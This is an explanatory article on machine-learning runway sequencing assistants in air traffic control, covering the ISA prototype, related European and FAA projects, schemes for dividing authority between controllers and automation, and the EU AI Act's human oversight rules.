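# Air traffic controllers and AI runway sequencing: authority to override, and the ability to work without the assistant

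## How aircraft are put in order for a runway, and what the AI assistant does

A runway serves one aircraft at a time, so somebody has to decide which aircraft goes next. At an airport with a control tower, that person is the tower controller, a licensed air traffic controller who gives each aircraft clearance (authorisation) to land, line up or take off. The planned order in which aircraft use the runway is called the runway sequence.

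Controllers have had software to help them plan sequences for more than twenty years. Some newer research prototypes use machine learning to predict when aircraft will reach the runway, then propose a complete order for landings and take-offs and revise it as traffic changes. The controller may refuse the proposal, but how useful that right is depends on whether the controller can judge a proposal in the few seconds available and can still run the runway with the software switched off. Both abilities depend on how hard the ordering problem is and how much of it the software takes over.

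### Two streams of traffic on one runway

Many airports use a single runway for both landings and take-offs, an arrangement known as mixed mode. Approach controllers, who work from radar, line arriving aircraft up for the final descent and hand them over to the tower with the spacing largely fixed. An aircraft on final approach must either land or make a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away, and controllers have to fit the aircraft into the sequence again. Departures can wait, although this burns fuel and causes delay. The tower controller therefore mostly takes the arrivals as given and looks for gaps between them for departures.

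A departure can use a gap between two landings only if the first aircraft has time to slow down and leave the runway, and the departing aircraft then has time to roll and lift off before the next arrival gets too close. *Real-time optimal delay minimization algorithms for aircraft on a same runway* (2026) uses $T_D$ for the minimum time from a landing to the take-off that follows, and $D_T$ for the minimum time from a take-off to the landing that follows. A departure fits between two landings if they are at least $T_D + D_T$ apart.

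Several other constraints affect the order. Every aircraft leaves wake turbulence, rotating air that can upset the aircraft behind, and a heavier aircraft leaves a stronger wake. Slides by EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, list the minimum spacing for wake turbulence alongside the time an arrival occupies the runway and the minimum distance that radar surveillance permits. The largest of these sets the spacing between two arrivals. A departure can use a gap only if it has taxied to the runway in time, which depends on where it was parked. Some departures also have a calculated take-off time, a slot meant to keep the airspace along the route or the destination within its capacity. A flight that misses its slot may need a new one.

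Landing order affects how many aircraft a runway can handle. Suppose two heavy and two medium aircraft are arriving, and a medium needs 5 nautical miles behind a heavy, a heavy needs 4 behind a heavy, and every other pair needs 3. (These are round figures; the real ones depend on the separation scheme in force.) If the types alternate with a heavy in front, the gaps are 5, 3 and 5 miles, or 13 in total. If both mediums land first, the gaps are 3, 3 and 4 miles, or 10 in total. At 140 knots, the 3-mile difference is about 77 seconds, enough for one more medium arrival.

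Now let departures wait at the runway, and suppose that each needs a 5-mile gap between landings.

| Landing order | Gaps required (miles) | Total, no departures | Total, one departure | Total, two departures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy, medium, heavy, medium | 5 + 3 + 5 | 13 | 13 | 13 |
| Medium, medium, heavy, heavy | 3 + 3 + 4 | 10 | 11 | 13 |

In the alternating order, the gaps behind the heavy aircraft are already long enough, so two departures fit without delaying the arrivals. In the grouped order, the spacing has to be lengthened for each departure, and by the second the time advantage is gone. This calculation leaves out the wakes of the departing aircraft, which would complicate it further, but it shows that the best order for arrivals alone need not be the best for the runway. A planner who considered only arrivals would choose the grouped order, which leaves no gaps long enough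 for departures.

The number of possible orders also grows quickly with the number of aircraft. Ten aircraft could in principle use a runway in 3,628,800 orders, but most of these are impractical because aircraft on final approach do not overtake one another and those queueing on a taxiway rarely can. If five arrivals and five departures each keep their own order, they can still be merged in 252 ways. Controllers rely on practised judgement about which gaps will work, rather than comparing all of these one by one.

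### Planning tools already in use

Two kinds of conventional software support this work. An arrival manager estimates when each inbound flight will reach the runway, spaces those times out, and shows approach controllers how much time each aircraft should lose or gain. A departure manager works backwards from the runway, through the taxi times, to calculate when each aircraft should leave its stand. In *Integrated AMAN/DMAN* (2024), the supplier Frequentis describes a product that combines the two and says it has over two decades of experience deploying them. The European ATM Master Plan, which sets out how Europe intends to modernise its air traffic management, has the same goal, which it calls an integrated runway sequence. It lists the single mixed-mode runway among the most constrained cases.

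Other tools adjust the spacing between aircraft without changing their order. Aircraft slow down shortly before landing, and because the one in front slows first, the gap behind it shrinks. Controllers can now use a tool that allows for this compression when it applies wake turbulence separation rules, according to *Separation delivery tool increases capacity in the arrival stream*, a page from SESAR JU, the European Union's air traffic research partnership. According to the same page, a finer set of wake categories allows up to 8% more arrivals at airports such as Paris Charles de Gaulle and Heathrow. A related product, Intelligent Approach, calculates spacing from current conditions instead of set distances. SESAR JU reports that it is used at Heathrow, in Toronto and by the Dutch provider LVNL.

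A conventional arrival manager typically predicts a landing time from the flight plan, the aircraft's performance figures and the forecast wind, using equations that engineers wrote. A machine-learning tool derives the relation from records of earlier flights, so it can pick up patterns that nobody put into an equation, such as how aircraft slow down on a particular approach at a particular airport. TADA, a research project on a digital assistant for approach control, would train software to anticipate controllers' instructions. It would use data that controllers already generate, which rarely serve any purpose beyond live operations and reviews after the event, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's portal for research results.

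Old and new tools overlap, though. Researchers have applied machine learning to aircraft trajectories for over a decade. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) cites work by De Leege, van Paassen and Mulder from 2013. SESAR JU's *Enhanced optimised runway delivery for arrivals (eORD) with machine learning* describes a European project that adds learned predictions of final approach speed to an existing type of spacing tool. The controller would see much the same display, but the spacing would be based on better predictions.

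### Inside the Intelligent Sequence Assistant

The Intelligent Sequence Assistant, or ISA, is a prototype for the tower at Alicante Airport in Spain, which has one runway. It came out of HAIKU, a European project on AI assistants in aviation that ran from September 2022 to August 2025, according to DFKI, the German AI research centre that took part. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the prototype works and uses it as the test case for a method of assessing AI in safety-critical work.

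ISA's designers wanted the tower to handle more arrivals and departures safely, with less mental effort for controllers at peak hours. They also wanted the software to count movements and log events to give controllers a better picture of the traffic. ISA is most useful when something disrupts an existing plan. In an example from Stroeve and colleagues, a Ryanair aircraft is due to land, then a KLM aircraft is due to take off, and then a British Airways aircraft is due to land. The British Airways flight is approaching too fast. ISA can detect this when the aircraft is farther away than it would normally be when a controller noticed the problem. It proposes that the British Airways flight land second and the KLM flight wait. Without the change, the KLM crew might have to abort the take-off and the British Airways crew might have to go around.

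Five modules produce that proposal. A core module collects the incoming data, starts each calculation at the right time and passes the results on. The other four are the ones that matter for the controller's position. As Stroeve and colleagues describe the system, only the first of these four involves machine learning.

This is the module that predicts landing times. It takes an arriving aircraft's characteristics, position and speed, and it returns the number of seconds until touchdown. The method is XGBoost, a widely used program that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts a case through a chain of yes-or-no questions (is the aircraft more than eight miles out? is it flying faster than 180 knots?) and attaches a number to each end point. The first tree gives a rough prediction, the next one corrects the errors that remain, and so on through some number of trees $K$. The final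 prediction is the sum of their outputs, $\hat{y} = f_1(x) + f_2(x) + \dots + f_K(x)$, where $x$ stands for the data on the aircraft. (Stroeve and colleagues also attach the label "neural network-based" to ISA in a summary list, but their description of the modules mentions only XGBoost, which is not a neural network.)

ISA has two such models, one for each direction in which aircraft can use the runway. Their training data came from about 1,000 hours of training simulations of traffic at Alicante, with roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 departures. The number of examples looks respectable for a model of this type, but their origin is a weaker point, since simulated aircraft fly the way the simulator's programmers made them fly, in whatever wind the exercise sets. Stroeve and colleagues warn that the predictions may not hold up in real operations, with unusual winds and military aircraft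 with odd speed profiles as likely sources of error. A decision tree also attaches fixed numbers to its end points and cannot extend a trend, so it treats an aircraft faster than any in the training data much like the fastest one it was built on. Stroeve and colleagues recommend developing the module further with data from real operations.

The predicted landing times then go to the module that calculates the sequence, and here the method is conventional mathematical optimisation. Besides the landing times, it takes in the departures' gates, taxi times and take-off slots, along with each aircraft's model and wake category. In the textbook form of such a problem, each aircraft $i$ gets a runway time $t_i$, which may not be earlier than the moment it can reach the runway. For every pair of aircraft, one must follow the other at a sufficient interval:

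$$t_j \ge t_i + s_{ij} \quad \text{or} \quad t_i \ge t_j + s_{ji}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ is the separation required when $j$ follows $i$. It can depend on which aircraft goes first. In the example above, a medium aircraft needed 5 miles behind a heavy, but a heavy needed only 3 behind a medium. A yes-or-no variable records which of the two conditions applies, and the program searches for the combination that minimises some total, such as delay. For its version of the problem, ISA uses two standard solvers, the commercial CPLEX and the free GNU Linear Programming Kit, neither of which learns from past traffic.

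Current research often combines a learned traffic predictor with a mathematical optimiser. *A Data-Driven Model Predictive Control Framework for Multi-Aircraft TMA Routing* (2025) does this, with an optimiser that recalculates landing times, routes and speeds at intervals as traffic changes.

The division matters to a controller because the two parts fail in different ways. Engineers can inspect the optimiser's rules line by line and check that it never proposes a spacing below the minimum. But the optimiser treats the predicted landing time as exact. If the prediction is twenty seconds out, the optimiser produces an order for a situation that doesn't exist, and on the screen it looks just like a good one. Stroeve and colleagues work through such a case, in which ISA overestimates the time before an arrival reaches the runway and moves a departure ahead of it. The controller, distracted for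 a moment, clears the departure late, and the arriving crew has to go around. They suggest that ISA should show how uncertain its advice is, which the prototype does not do.

The explanation module compares sequence calculations and describes the differences in text, at up to six levels of detail. The most detailed level is meant for a data analyst, while a busy controller gets a headline, for example that the British Airways flight is approaching too fast. The controller can check this against the radar or the view from the window, but it doesn't show whether the landing-time model is reliable in the current wind.

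The last module, the display, shows ISA's sequence on the electronic flight strips, the on-screen labels that tower controllers use to track each flight. Departures are green and arrivals are orange. When ISA proposes a change, the position numbers blink and a magenta box with an arrow marks the aircraft that has moved. Controllers accept or reject the change through the clearances they give next, and they can also switch the suggestions off. ISA does not issue clearances. It ranks as Level 2A in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) scheme, which means the human keeps full authority.

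### How close such tools are to real towers

Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a scale of readiness levels from 1, a basic principle, to 9, a system proven in operation. Stroeve and colleagues list ISA at level 5 to 6, but their detailed assessment is slightly stricter. The final prototype completed level 5. It could have reached level 6 in a simulator trial with licensed controllers, but the trial showed enough need for improvement that they consider that level not yet achieved. They say ISA cannot yet move on to level 7, which would mean testing in an operational environment. ISA has not gone into service at Alicante.

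Another European project, ORCI (Optimised Runway Centreline Interception), has a narrower task. It is meant for the approach controllers who turn arriving aircraft onto the final approach path. The timing of that turn largely determines the gap to the aircraft in front. SESAR JU's *ORCI* describes a what-if calculation that shows how far apart two arrivals would be on joining the final approach if the controller began the turn instruction now. The tool does not propose a landing order, and the controller still decides when to turn the aircraft.

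The project's choice of method differs from ISA's. The researchers used three months of real radar data from each airport, Barcelona and Lisbon, and kept a quarter for testing. They tried XGBoost and other methods but preferred linear regression, which predicts using a weighted sum of the inputs. CORDIS's *Optimised Runway Centreline Interception* attributes this choice to a balance between accuracy and interpretability. At Barcelona, one model covers the start of the turn and another covers the phase in which the aircraft settles on the final approach path. Lisbon has a different approach layout and uses two models, one for each side from which the following aircraft may come.

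CORDIS's *Enhancing final approach management with AI* puts the average error at about 0.4 nautical miles, and the project's coordinator reports that controllers called this a good starting point. The error is about 13% of a required gap of 3 miles, or about eight seconds of flight at 180 knots, and some predictions are further out than the average. A controller who sees a forecast of 3.2 miles where the minimum is 3 could not safely rely on it, and would have to add a margin that uses up part of the capacity the tool is supposed to gain. ORCI is also at an earlier stage than ISA. CORDIS lists an economic evaluation for readiness level 2 among the project's results, and the project was due to end in November 2026.

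In July 2026 Stroeve and colleagues wrote that no AI-based system was in operational use in air traffic control rooms or cockpits, apart from some uses that are not critical to safety, such as better weather prediction. Projects that would change this, such as ASTAIR, are still in research. CORDIS's *AI is coming to a control tower near you* presents ASTAIR as a way to relieve controllers of routine taxiing movements. The supplier Thales says in its *TopSky* material that its sequencer for arrivals and departures uses AI and historical traffic to improve its estimates. A vendor's description of its product is weaker evidence than a control room that relies on it, but it suggests that machine learning may reach towers as an upgrade to a familiar arrival manager before it arrives as a new assistant like ISA.

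In September 2026, the United States Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) introduced SMART, an AI-based planning system that cost $875 million, according to KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* (2026). Scripps News' *FAA turns to AI to cut delays and shorten flights nationwide* reported that the system began around Washington, expanded to Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville in October, and was nationwide by November. SMART uses about 200 data streams, including weather, traffic flows and controller staffing, to predict congestion and suggest other routes or departure times.

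SMART uses AI in live air traffic management, but it does not put aircraft in order for a runway the way a tower controller does. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes the system as a planning layer and leaves the separation of aircraft to controllers. FLYING reported that the plan before the launch was to start with airspace at 24,000 feet and above. The system's closest function to runway sequencing is putting arrivals in sequence hours ahead, one of several functions Jordan lists in *FAA taps AI to ease air traffic jams for Charlotte's airport*.

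People do reject some of the AI tool's suggestions. On one day in November, FAA facilities in the Atlanta area accepted 50 of 58 recommended reroutes, according to Delta Air Lines figures in *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (Hurt, 2026). Each recommendation goes to the FAA's command centre, then the local facility and then the airline, and any of them can stop it. A tower controller using ISA would have to decide without this chain of reviewers, while the arriving aircraft was already on its way to the runway.

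## What final authority means and how it can be divided

ISA is meant to leave the controller with full authority. Full authority can mean the right to decide, the practical ability to do so, the duty to get the result right, or the obligation to explain it afterwards. A controller can have one of these without the others.

### Authority, control, responsibility and accountability

Authority is the right to decide. A licence, a rule or an employer grants it, and it exists whether or not anyone uses it. Final authority over the runway sequence is the right to decide which sequence the aircraft follow, whatever the assistant suggests. Control is the ability to put that decision into effect. It requires a correct picture of the traffic, enough time to choose, and a way to reach the crews.

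Responsibility is the duty that comes with a task. For Stroeve and colleagues, it means that the people in charge of a task accept the consequences of their decisions, right or wrong. Accountability is the obligation to explain a decision afterwards to someone entitled to ask, such as an employer or a safety investigator. Stroeve and colleagues also apply the word to organisations, which should let outsiders audit the data and algorithms, record the trade-offs they made between aims, and provide redress if the system contributes to harm. Legal liability for damage is a separate question with its own rules.

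In the earlier example, a KLM aircraft is waiting to take off while a British Airways aircraft approaches. Suppose the British Airways flight is 4 nautical miles from the runway at 140 knots, or about 103 seconds away, and the KLM crew need 90 seconds to line up, take off and leave the runway clear. The controller has 13 seconds in which to send the KLM flight first. ISA now proposes landing the British Airways flight first. If the controller spends ten seconds considering this, three are left. After that, the controller still has the formal authority to put the KLM flight first, but can no longer do so without sending the British Airways flight around.

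Other combinations are just as common. A trainee speaking on the frequency has control of the aircraft, but the instructor sitting alongside keeps the authority. If another transmission blocks the frequency, the controller remains responsible for the runway but can't reach either crew. A manager who put the assistant into service may have to account for its weakness in strong winds, despite having no say in that day's landings.

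Stroeve and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind in ISA. They warn that a controller might rely on it too much while remaining responsible for the result, and that nobody had defined its developers' responsibilities. To illustrate their method, they assessed ISA in seven areas. They could not rule out an unacceptable rating in two of them, responsibility and liability.

### Consent, veto, supervision and no intervention

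The simplest way to distinguish divisions of authority is by what happens if the controller does nothing. An assistant that needs consent acts only after the controller approves, so an unanswered proposal changes nothing. An assistant subject to a veto announces what it is about to do and goes ahead unless the controller stops it in time. A supervised assistant acts immediately, while the controller watches and intervenes if necessary. An assistant can also be built so that the controller cannot intervene.

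These arrangements all fit on a ten-step scale by the engineer Thomas Sheridan, which Kirwan (2025) reproduces in *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation*. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At step six, the human has a limited time to veto it. At step seven, the computer acts and then informs the human, and at step ten it ignores the human. The difference between steps five and six matters when a controller is too busy to look at the screen, because not responding in effect refuses the proposal at step five and accepts it at step six.

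EASA's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (2024) sets out levels of AI that differ in how much authority the user keeps. At Level 1, the user makes every decision and carries out every action, while the AI improves the user's information (1A) or helps with the choice (1B). At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, but the user oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 2A (cooperation), the system works towards the user's goal under a fixed division of tasks. At Level 2B (collaboration), the user and system share a goal and can reassign tasks as they go. At Level 3, the system has full authority, with a human monitoring it remotely (3A) or no human involved (3B).

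A newer EASA table adds a Level 0 to the scheme, for AI that gathers and analyses information without any link to decisions. EASA (2026) also consulted until August on draft guidance that extends to Level 3.

SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap* describes the same progression from the human's side. The controller starts as an "enhanced decision-maker", who chooses among options the automation offers. A "director" receives a single best solution, improves it where necessary and has the final say. A "supervisor" decides which aircraft or tasks the automation handles and can override it. A "safeguarder" oversees a system that runs by itself but suggests handing work back to the controller when it nears its design limits.

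| Arrangement | If the controller does nothing | Nearest EASA level | Human role (SESAR level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts only after consent | Nothing happens | 2A | Director (2) |
| Acts unless vetoed | It acts when the time is up | 2B | Supervisor (3) |
| Acts while a human supervises | It acts at once | 2B or 3A | Supervisor (3) or safeguarder (4) |
| Acts with no possible intervention | It acts at once | 3B | None (5) |

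The table omits Levels 1A and 1B, which correspond to SESAR levels 0 and 1, because the AI carries out no actions by itself at those levels.

The fit is rough because EASA sorts systems by who selects and carries out an action and by how flexibly human and machine share the work, and neither criterion determines what happens to an unanswered proposal. A veto system with a fixed list of tasks could meet the wording of 2A, but Stroeve and colleagues' comparison of the two scales would put it at 2B, where the system implements its own solution and the operator overrides it if necessary. The sources also disagree about how much authority the human keeps. Stroeve and colleagues write that the human has full authority at 2A, while EASA describes Level 2 as a whole as a partial release of authority to the system, with the user accountable throughout. A controller who is told only that a new tool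 is "Level 2A" therefore can't know what it will do if nobody responds to a proposal.

In its roadmap, SESAR expects European air traffic management to work at level 0 in 2030, at level 2 by 2035, and at level 4 in certain phases of flight by 2045. A controller who qualifies in 2026 at age 22 would then be 41, and could spend the rest of their career overseeing a system that makes most of the decisions.

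### Whether ISA's concept changed

Kirwan's article describes the HAIKU project's tower assistant in two ways. In the introduction, it is a digital assistant for remote towers that takes over repetitive tasks from the controller. The controller watches for anything abnormal, such as a go-around or an aircraft that fails to leave the runway, and the AI "can take certain actions unless the controller vetoes them". Kirwan later calls the assistant ISA and says it gives advice at Level 2A, but also writes that it "will implement the change" if the controller does nothing for a short time.

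Kirwan also co-wrote the 2026 account by Stroeve and colleagues, which describes a version of the assistant that only makes suggestions. If the controller doesn't respond to a proposed change, the numbers on the flight strips stop blinking after ten seconds and the new order stays.

The most likely explanation is that the project narrowed its concept from an assistant that performs routine actions to one that proposes a sequence, and that the introduction of Kirwan's article kept the older wording. The project gave both versions the same use-case number, but neither publication reports a change, so this is an inference. The timed "implementation" is easier to reconcile with the 2026 account, because when the time runs out, a new order takes effect on the screen but no aircraft receives an instruction.

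ISA cannot issue a clearance, even with the controller's consent, but it can change the displayed plan unless the controller objects. If the clearance is the action that determines the level, ISA looks more like EASA's Level 1, where the user carries out everything. The argument for Level 2A is that ISA reorders the strips by itself.

Suppose the controller looks away for fifteen seconds because of a vehicle near the runway. With a veto system that controlled clearances, the KLM crew could by then have received an instruction that nobody in the tower had chosen. With ISA, no aircraft has moved, but the strips show a sequence the controller never agreed to, and the next clearance may follow it. If unanswered proposals lapsed, the controller would come back to the old plan, which they had already thought through. That isn't always safer, because the old plan might have the British Airways flight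 catching up with the KLM take-off.

### Dividing the flights instead of the decisions

In each of these arrangements, the human and the machine work on the same decision in turn. De Rooij, Tisza and Borst (2024), in *Flight-Based Control Allocation*, see this as a large part of the problem, because checking whether a computer's solution is feasible may take a controller at least as long as finding one unaided. They propose dividing the traffic instead, so that the controller has full authority over some flights and the computer over the rest.

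Six controllers from the Maastricht centre tried this in a simulator. The centre handles traffic above 24,500 feet over the Benelux countries and part of Germany. Each controller worked the same 95-minute scenario with 104 flights. Coloured labels showed suggestions for which flights to keep and which to hand over. The suggestions followed a different rule for each controller, such as how far a flight had to climb or which sector it entered first. The controllers had the final say and could take a flight back at any time.

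Most of the controllers largely ignored the suggested division, but all six handed at least half of their traffic to the automation. Across the group, flights were under manual control for only 23% of the flight time. The controllers seem to have been fairly willing to give up authority over individual flights as long as they could choose which ones. However, the conditions favored the automation. There was no wind or radio traffic, the simulated pilots obeyed instantly, and the computer followed simple rules that the controllers could predict.

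The difficult cases were conflicts between one of the computer's flights and one of the controller's. The controller had to solve all of these, because the computer had no information about the controller's plans. *Human-Automation Flight Allocation in Shared Air Traffic Control* (De Rooij, 2025) later compared two ways of dividing the traffic. Controllers preferred dividing flights by how they affect one another to dividing them by traffic flow, and the preferred method was slightly more efficient. De Rooij also concluded that the automation should be able to give the same instructions as a controller and work within the same agreements with neighbouring units, which would reduce these mixed conflicts.

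One advantage of the approach, according to de Rooij, is that no flight is ever under mixed authority. Most of that advantage disappears on a single runway, because every aircraft in the queue affects the time left for the next, whereas two aircraft at high altitude can pass through a sector without affecting each other. If a computer controlled the British Airways flight and the controller had the KLM flight, each would have full authority over one aircraft, but neither would have authority over the gap between them.

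### An assistant that takes over when the controller is busy

CODA, another European project, let the division of authority change with the controller's workload, even within a single shift. Its assistant is for controllers who handle aircraft en route, between airports. *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control* (Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues, 2026) specifies three modes for the assistant. In the manual mode, it only monitors and informs. In Proactive-Light, it offers to take over a task and waits for approval. In Proactive-Strong, it takes the task, notifies the controller and allows a short time for a veto.

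Three measures determine the mode: the complexity of the traffic, the number of tasks waiting, and an estimate of the controller's mental state from physiological and behavioural signals. Each gets a value from 1 (low) to 3 (high), once for the present, $X_c$, and once as a short-term prediction, $X_p$. The score for each measure is

$$S_X = w_c X_c + w_p X_p,$$

where the two weights add up to 1. The highest of the three scores counts. With equal weights, traffic that is at 2 now and heading for 3 scores 2.5. The mode changes only when the score has stayed beyond a threshold for a set time, and separate thresholds for stepping up and stepping down keep the assistant from flickering between modes. If the estimate of the controller's mental state is missing or unreliable, the assistant can't enter Proactive-Strong at all.

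The specification limits the assistant to non-critical tasks, and whether an instruction is critical can depend on its purpose. The assistant may support a speed change that smooths the traffic flow, but the controller must handle one that keeps two aircraft apart. Veyrié and colleagues also list queue management among the tasks that the controller may never delegate. By that standard, the controller would remain responsible for the runway sequence however busy the tower was.

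Eight experienced controllers took part in the design workshops, and the two in the last one criticized the veto. The prototype allowed five seconds, which they called "much too short". They said ten would be better and fifteen better still. They also wanted to be able to take a task back at any point before the assistant had started on it. Two people are a small basis for a design rule, but their answer shows that a veto might work badly on a runway. In the KLM example the controller had 13 seconds in all, so a 15-second veto period would have run past the time available for the decision.

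*Human-Machine Performance Envelope* (Bonelli, 2025) describes CODA's final simulation, held in Madrid in March 2025 with four controllers. For technical reasons, the prototype allocated whole flights instead of tasks. In one setting the controller had to approve each transfer, and in the other flights went to the AI automatically but the controller could take them back. The simulation therefore tested a broader handover of authority than the 2026 specification allows.

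Controllers were more vigilant and less stressed, and there were fewer conflicts at peak traffic, but their mental workload did not change significantly. Bonelli attributes this to the time it took to learn the system and the need to monitor the aircraft the AI was managing. CODA's project website lists workload among the improvements, but Bonelli's slides don't support this. Four participants are too few to settle the question, but Bonelli's explanation is plausible, because the right to take a flight back is of little use unless the controller keeps watching it.

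### Where the controller's authority already stops

Even in a tower without AI, other people and systems can overrule a controller or limit the choices available. Pilots are the most obvious example, because international rules give the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft. If the tower clears the KLM flight for an immediate take-off and the crew reply that they are unable, the aircraft stays where it is and the controller has to work out another sequence. The crew, in turn, may not take off without a clearance. A take-off therefore needs both sides to agree, and the controller's authority over the sequence is the authority to decide which clearance to offer, to whom and when.

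A collision-avoidance alert goes further, because it takes precedence over a clearance the crew have already accepted. This precedence became explicit after the accident at Überlingen in southern Germany on 1 July 2002. A Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing 757 freighter were converging at the same height, and the controller in Zurich told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seconds later TCAS, a system on board both aircraft that coordinates their escape manoeuvres, gave the Tupolev crew a command to climb and the Boeing crew a command to descend. The Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

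The controller did not know what TCAS had told the crews. German accident investigators later found that the rules and manuals on the use of TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The aircraft would probably have missed each other if both crews had followed TCAS, or if the Tupolev had descended as the controller asked and the Boeing had stayed level. They collided because there were two sources of instruction and no agreed rule for which took priority.

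The International Civil Aviation Organization then clarified that pilots are to follow a TCAS instruction even if it contradicts the controller. Once a crew reports such an instruction, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path until the crew reports that it is clear of the conflict. In the meantime, the controller is not responsible for separating that aircraft from others affected by the manoeuvre. The controller loses authority and responsibility at the same time, unlike a controller who remains responsible for a runway sequence after it is too late to change it. TCAS offers little help with runway sequencing, since it stops giving these instructions below about 1,000 feet, roughly three miles from touchdown on a normal approach.

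Supervisors limit the controller less drastically. Practice differs between towers, but a supervisor can typically restrict the rate of departures or replace the controller at the position. If the supervisor stops all departures for ten minutes, the controller has only arrivals to manage, but still issues the clearances and can object to an unsafe instruction. A supervisor might also order that ISA stay on during peak hours, in which case the controller could refuse any single suggestion but could not turn ISA off.

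The take-off slot is set outside the tower. In Europe, EUROCONTROL's network managers calculate it, normally with a tolerance from five minutes before to ten minutes after, so a flight with a 10:00 slot should leave between 09:55 and 10:10. This constraint still applies if the controller rejects ISA's sequence. If the controller moves the flight back at 10:08, even for a good reason, it may need a new slot, and a delay of a few minutes may become much longer.

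### Whether a human should have the last word

The argument for human final authority has several premises, and they are not equally secure:

1. A runway needs one decision-maker at a time.
2. The assistant will sometimes propose a bad sequence without any sign that something is wrong.
3. The controller can recognise such a proposal in time.
4. The controller can then put a better sequence into effect.
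5. The controller's rejections prevent more harm than they cause.
6. Whoever has to answer for a decision should have been able to make it.

The Überlingen collision is strong evidence that there must be a single decision-maker, but it doesn't show that this should be a human, since the rule that followed favours the machine. The ISA assistant can almost certainly be wrong, because its landing-time model was trained on simulated flights, and the model doesn't indicate how uncertain its predictions are. Whether a controller can put a better sequence into effect depends on how many seconds are left, as the KLM example showed.

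Controllers may not always recognise a bad proposal. Stroeve and colleagues describe a case in which ISA moves an arrival ahead of a departure, but the controller clears the departure anyway. If ISA has the landing time wrong, the controller was right and the departure leaves on time. If the arriving aircraft really has taken a shorter route, the controller was too optimistic and the arrival may have to go around. The controller takes the same action in both cases, which may look much alike from the tower.

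Some invented figures illustrate when the right to reject proposals is worth having. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 proposals are bad, and that the controller rejects 70% of the bad ones and 5% of the 980 good ones. That makes 14 useful rejections and 49 needless ones, so the right to reject is worth having only if an average bad proposal does at least 3.5 times as much harm as an average needless rejection. Now suppose the assistant improves, so that only 2 proposals in 1,000 are bad, while the controller's rejection rates stay the same. There are then 1.4 useful rejections and about 50 needless ones, and an average bad proposal has to do about 36 times as much harm as an average needless rejection.

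This is the best argument for giving the machine more authority, and it gets stronger as the assistant improves. De Rooij and colleagues' point about checking supports it, because a controller who has to redo the assistant's work gains little from having an assistant. Aviation already has a precedent in TCAS, whose instructions take priority over the controller's where seconds count and the machine has better information.

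TCAS is a limited precedent, because it has a single aim, works from signals that the aircraft exchange directly, and has authority only until the danger is over. A sequencing assistant has to weigh delays, slots and wake turbulence, using landing times that it can only predict. The premise about answering for decisions also counts against machine authority, at least under present arrangements. EASA leaves the user accountable at Level 2 and says that a transfer of authority at Level 3 will require specific thought about who is accountable. Until someone settles that, giving the machine more authority would leave controllers answering for decisions they did not make. The premise counts equally against blaming controllers for suggestions they had no time to judge.

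The required ratio of 36 is also easier to meet than it sounds, because the possible harms are so unequal. A needless rejection usually causes a few minutes' delay or, at worst, a go-around. A bad proposal that puts two aircraft on the runway together could kill hundreds of people. Most bad proposals would only cause some delay, however, and for those the human veto may well do more harm than it prevents. The case for human authority is therefore much stronger for some sequence changes than for others. A designer could let the assistant set the order of two departures that are both still taxiing, but require the controller's explicit consent before any departure moves ahead of an aircraft on final approach.

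## What laws and aviation rules require of human oversight

No European rule written for AI yet requires towers to give controllers a way to override a sequencing assistant. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, contains such a requirement, but it does not apply directly to air traffic control. The European Commission and EASA must first incorporate it into aviation law, and in late 2026 they are only partway through.

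### The oversight requirement in the AI Act

Article 14 covers AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. In the current text, which the European Commission's *Article 14* reproduces, people must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The main duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system. It either builds in the means of oversight or specifies what the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, should put in place. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

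- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, known as automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

ISA already offers most of the fourth item, but it does worse on the first, because it does not show how uncertain its predicted landing times are.

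The AI Act's provision on automation bias is weaker than it looks, because it requires only that people can remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on software. A controller may know about this tendency and still over-rely on the software when six aircraft are waiting. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act.

The stop requirement is poorly suited to runway sequencing. A factory machine can halt in a safe state, but if ISA stops, the arriving aircraft keep approaching at 140 knots. Stopping it is safe only if the controller knows the traffic and can carry on alone, so compliance would depend as much on the controller's skill as on the software.

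Article 14 also sets no minimum time for an override. In the earlier example, a controller with three seconds left to send the KLM flight first could still reject ISA's proposal, and on a lenient reading that would be enough. On a stricter reading, the word "effectively" would require enough time to judge the proposal, which three seconds may not allow. The stricter reading seems closer to the article's purpose, but the requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider could argue against it.

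### Why aviation has its own route

Article 2 of the Act limits which of its rules apply to products in sectors that already have their own approval systems, under the laws listed in Section B of the Act's first annex. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, contains the current wording. For high-risk AI in these products, the only provisions that apply in full are the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and Articles 102 to 112, which leaves out Article 14.

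Section B covers the civil aviation regulation only as far as it concerns unmanned aircraft and their equipment. The Act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but has no equivalent for air traffic. On a literal reading, a tower assistant is therefore not a high-risk system under the Act. Article 14 would not bind ISA's developers directly, whichever reading a court preferred.

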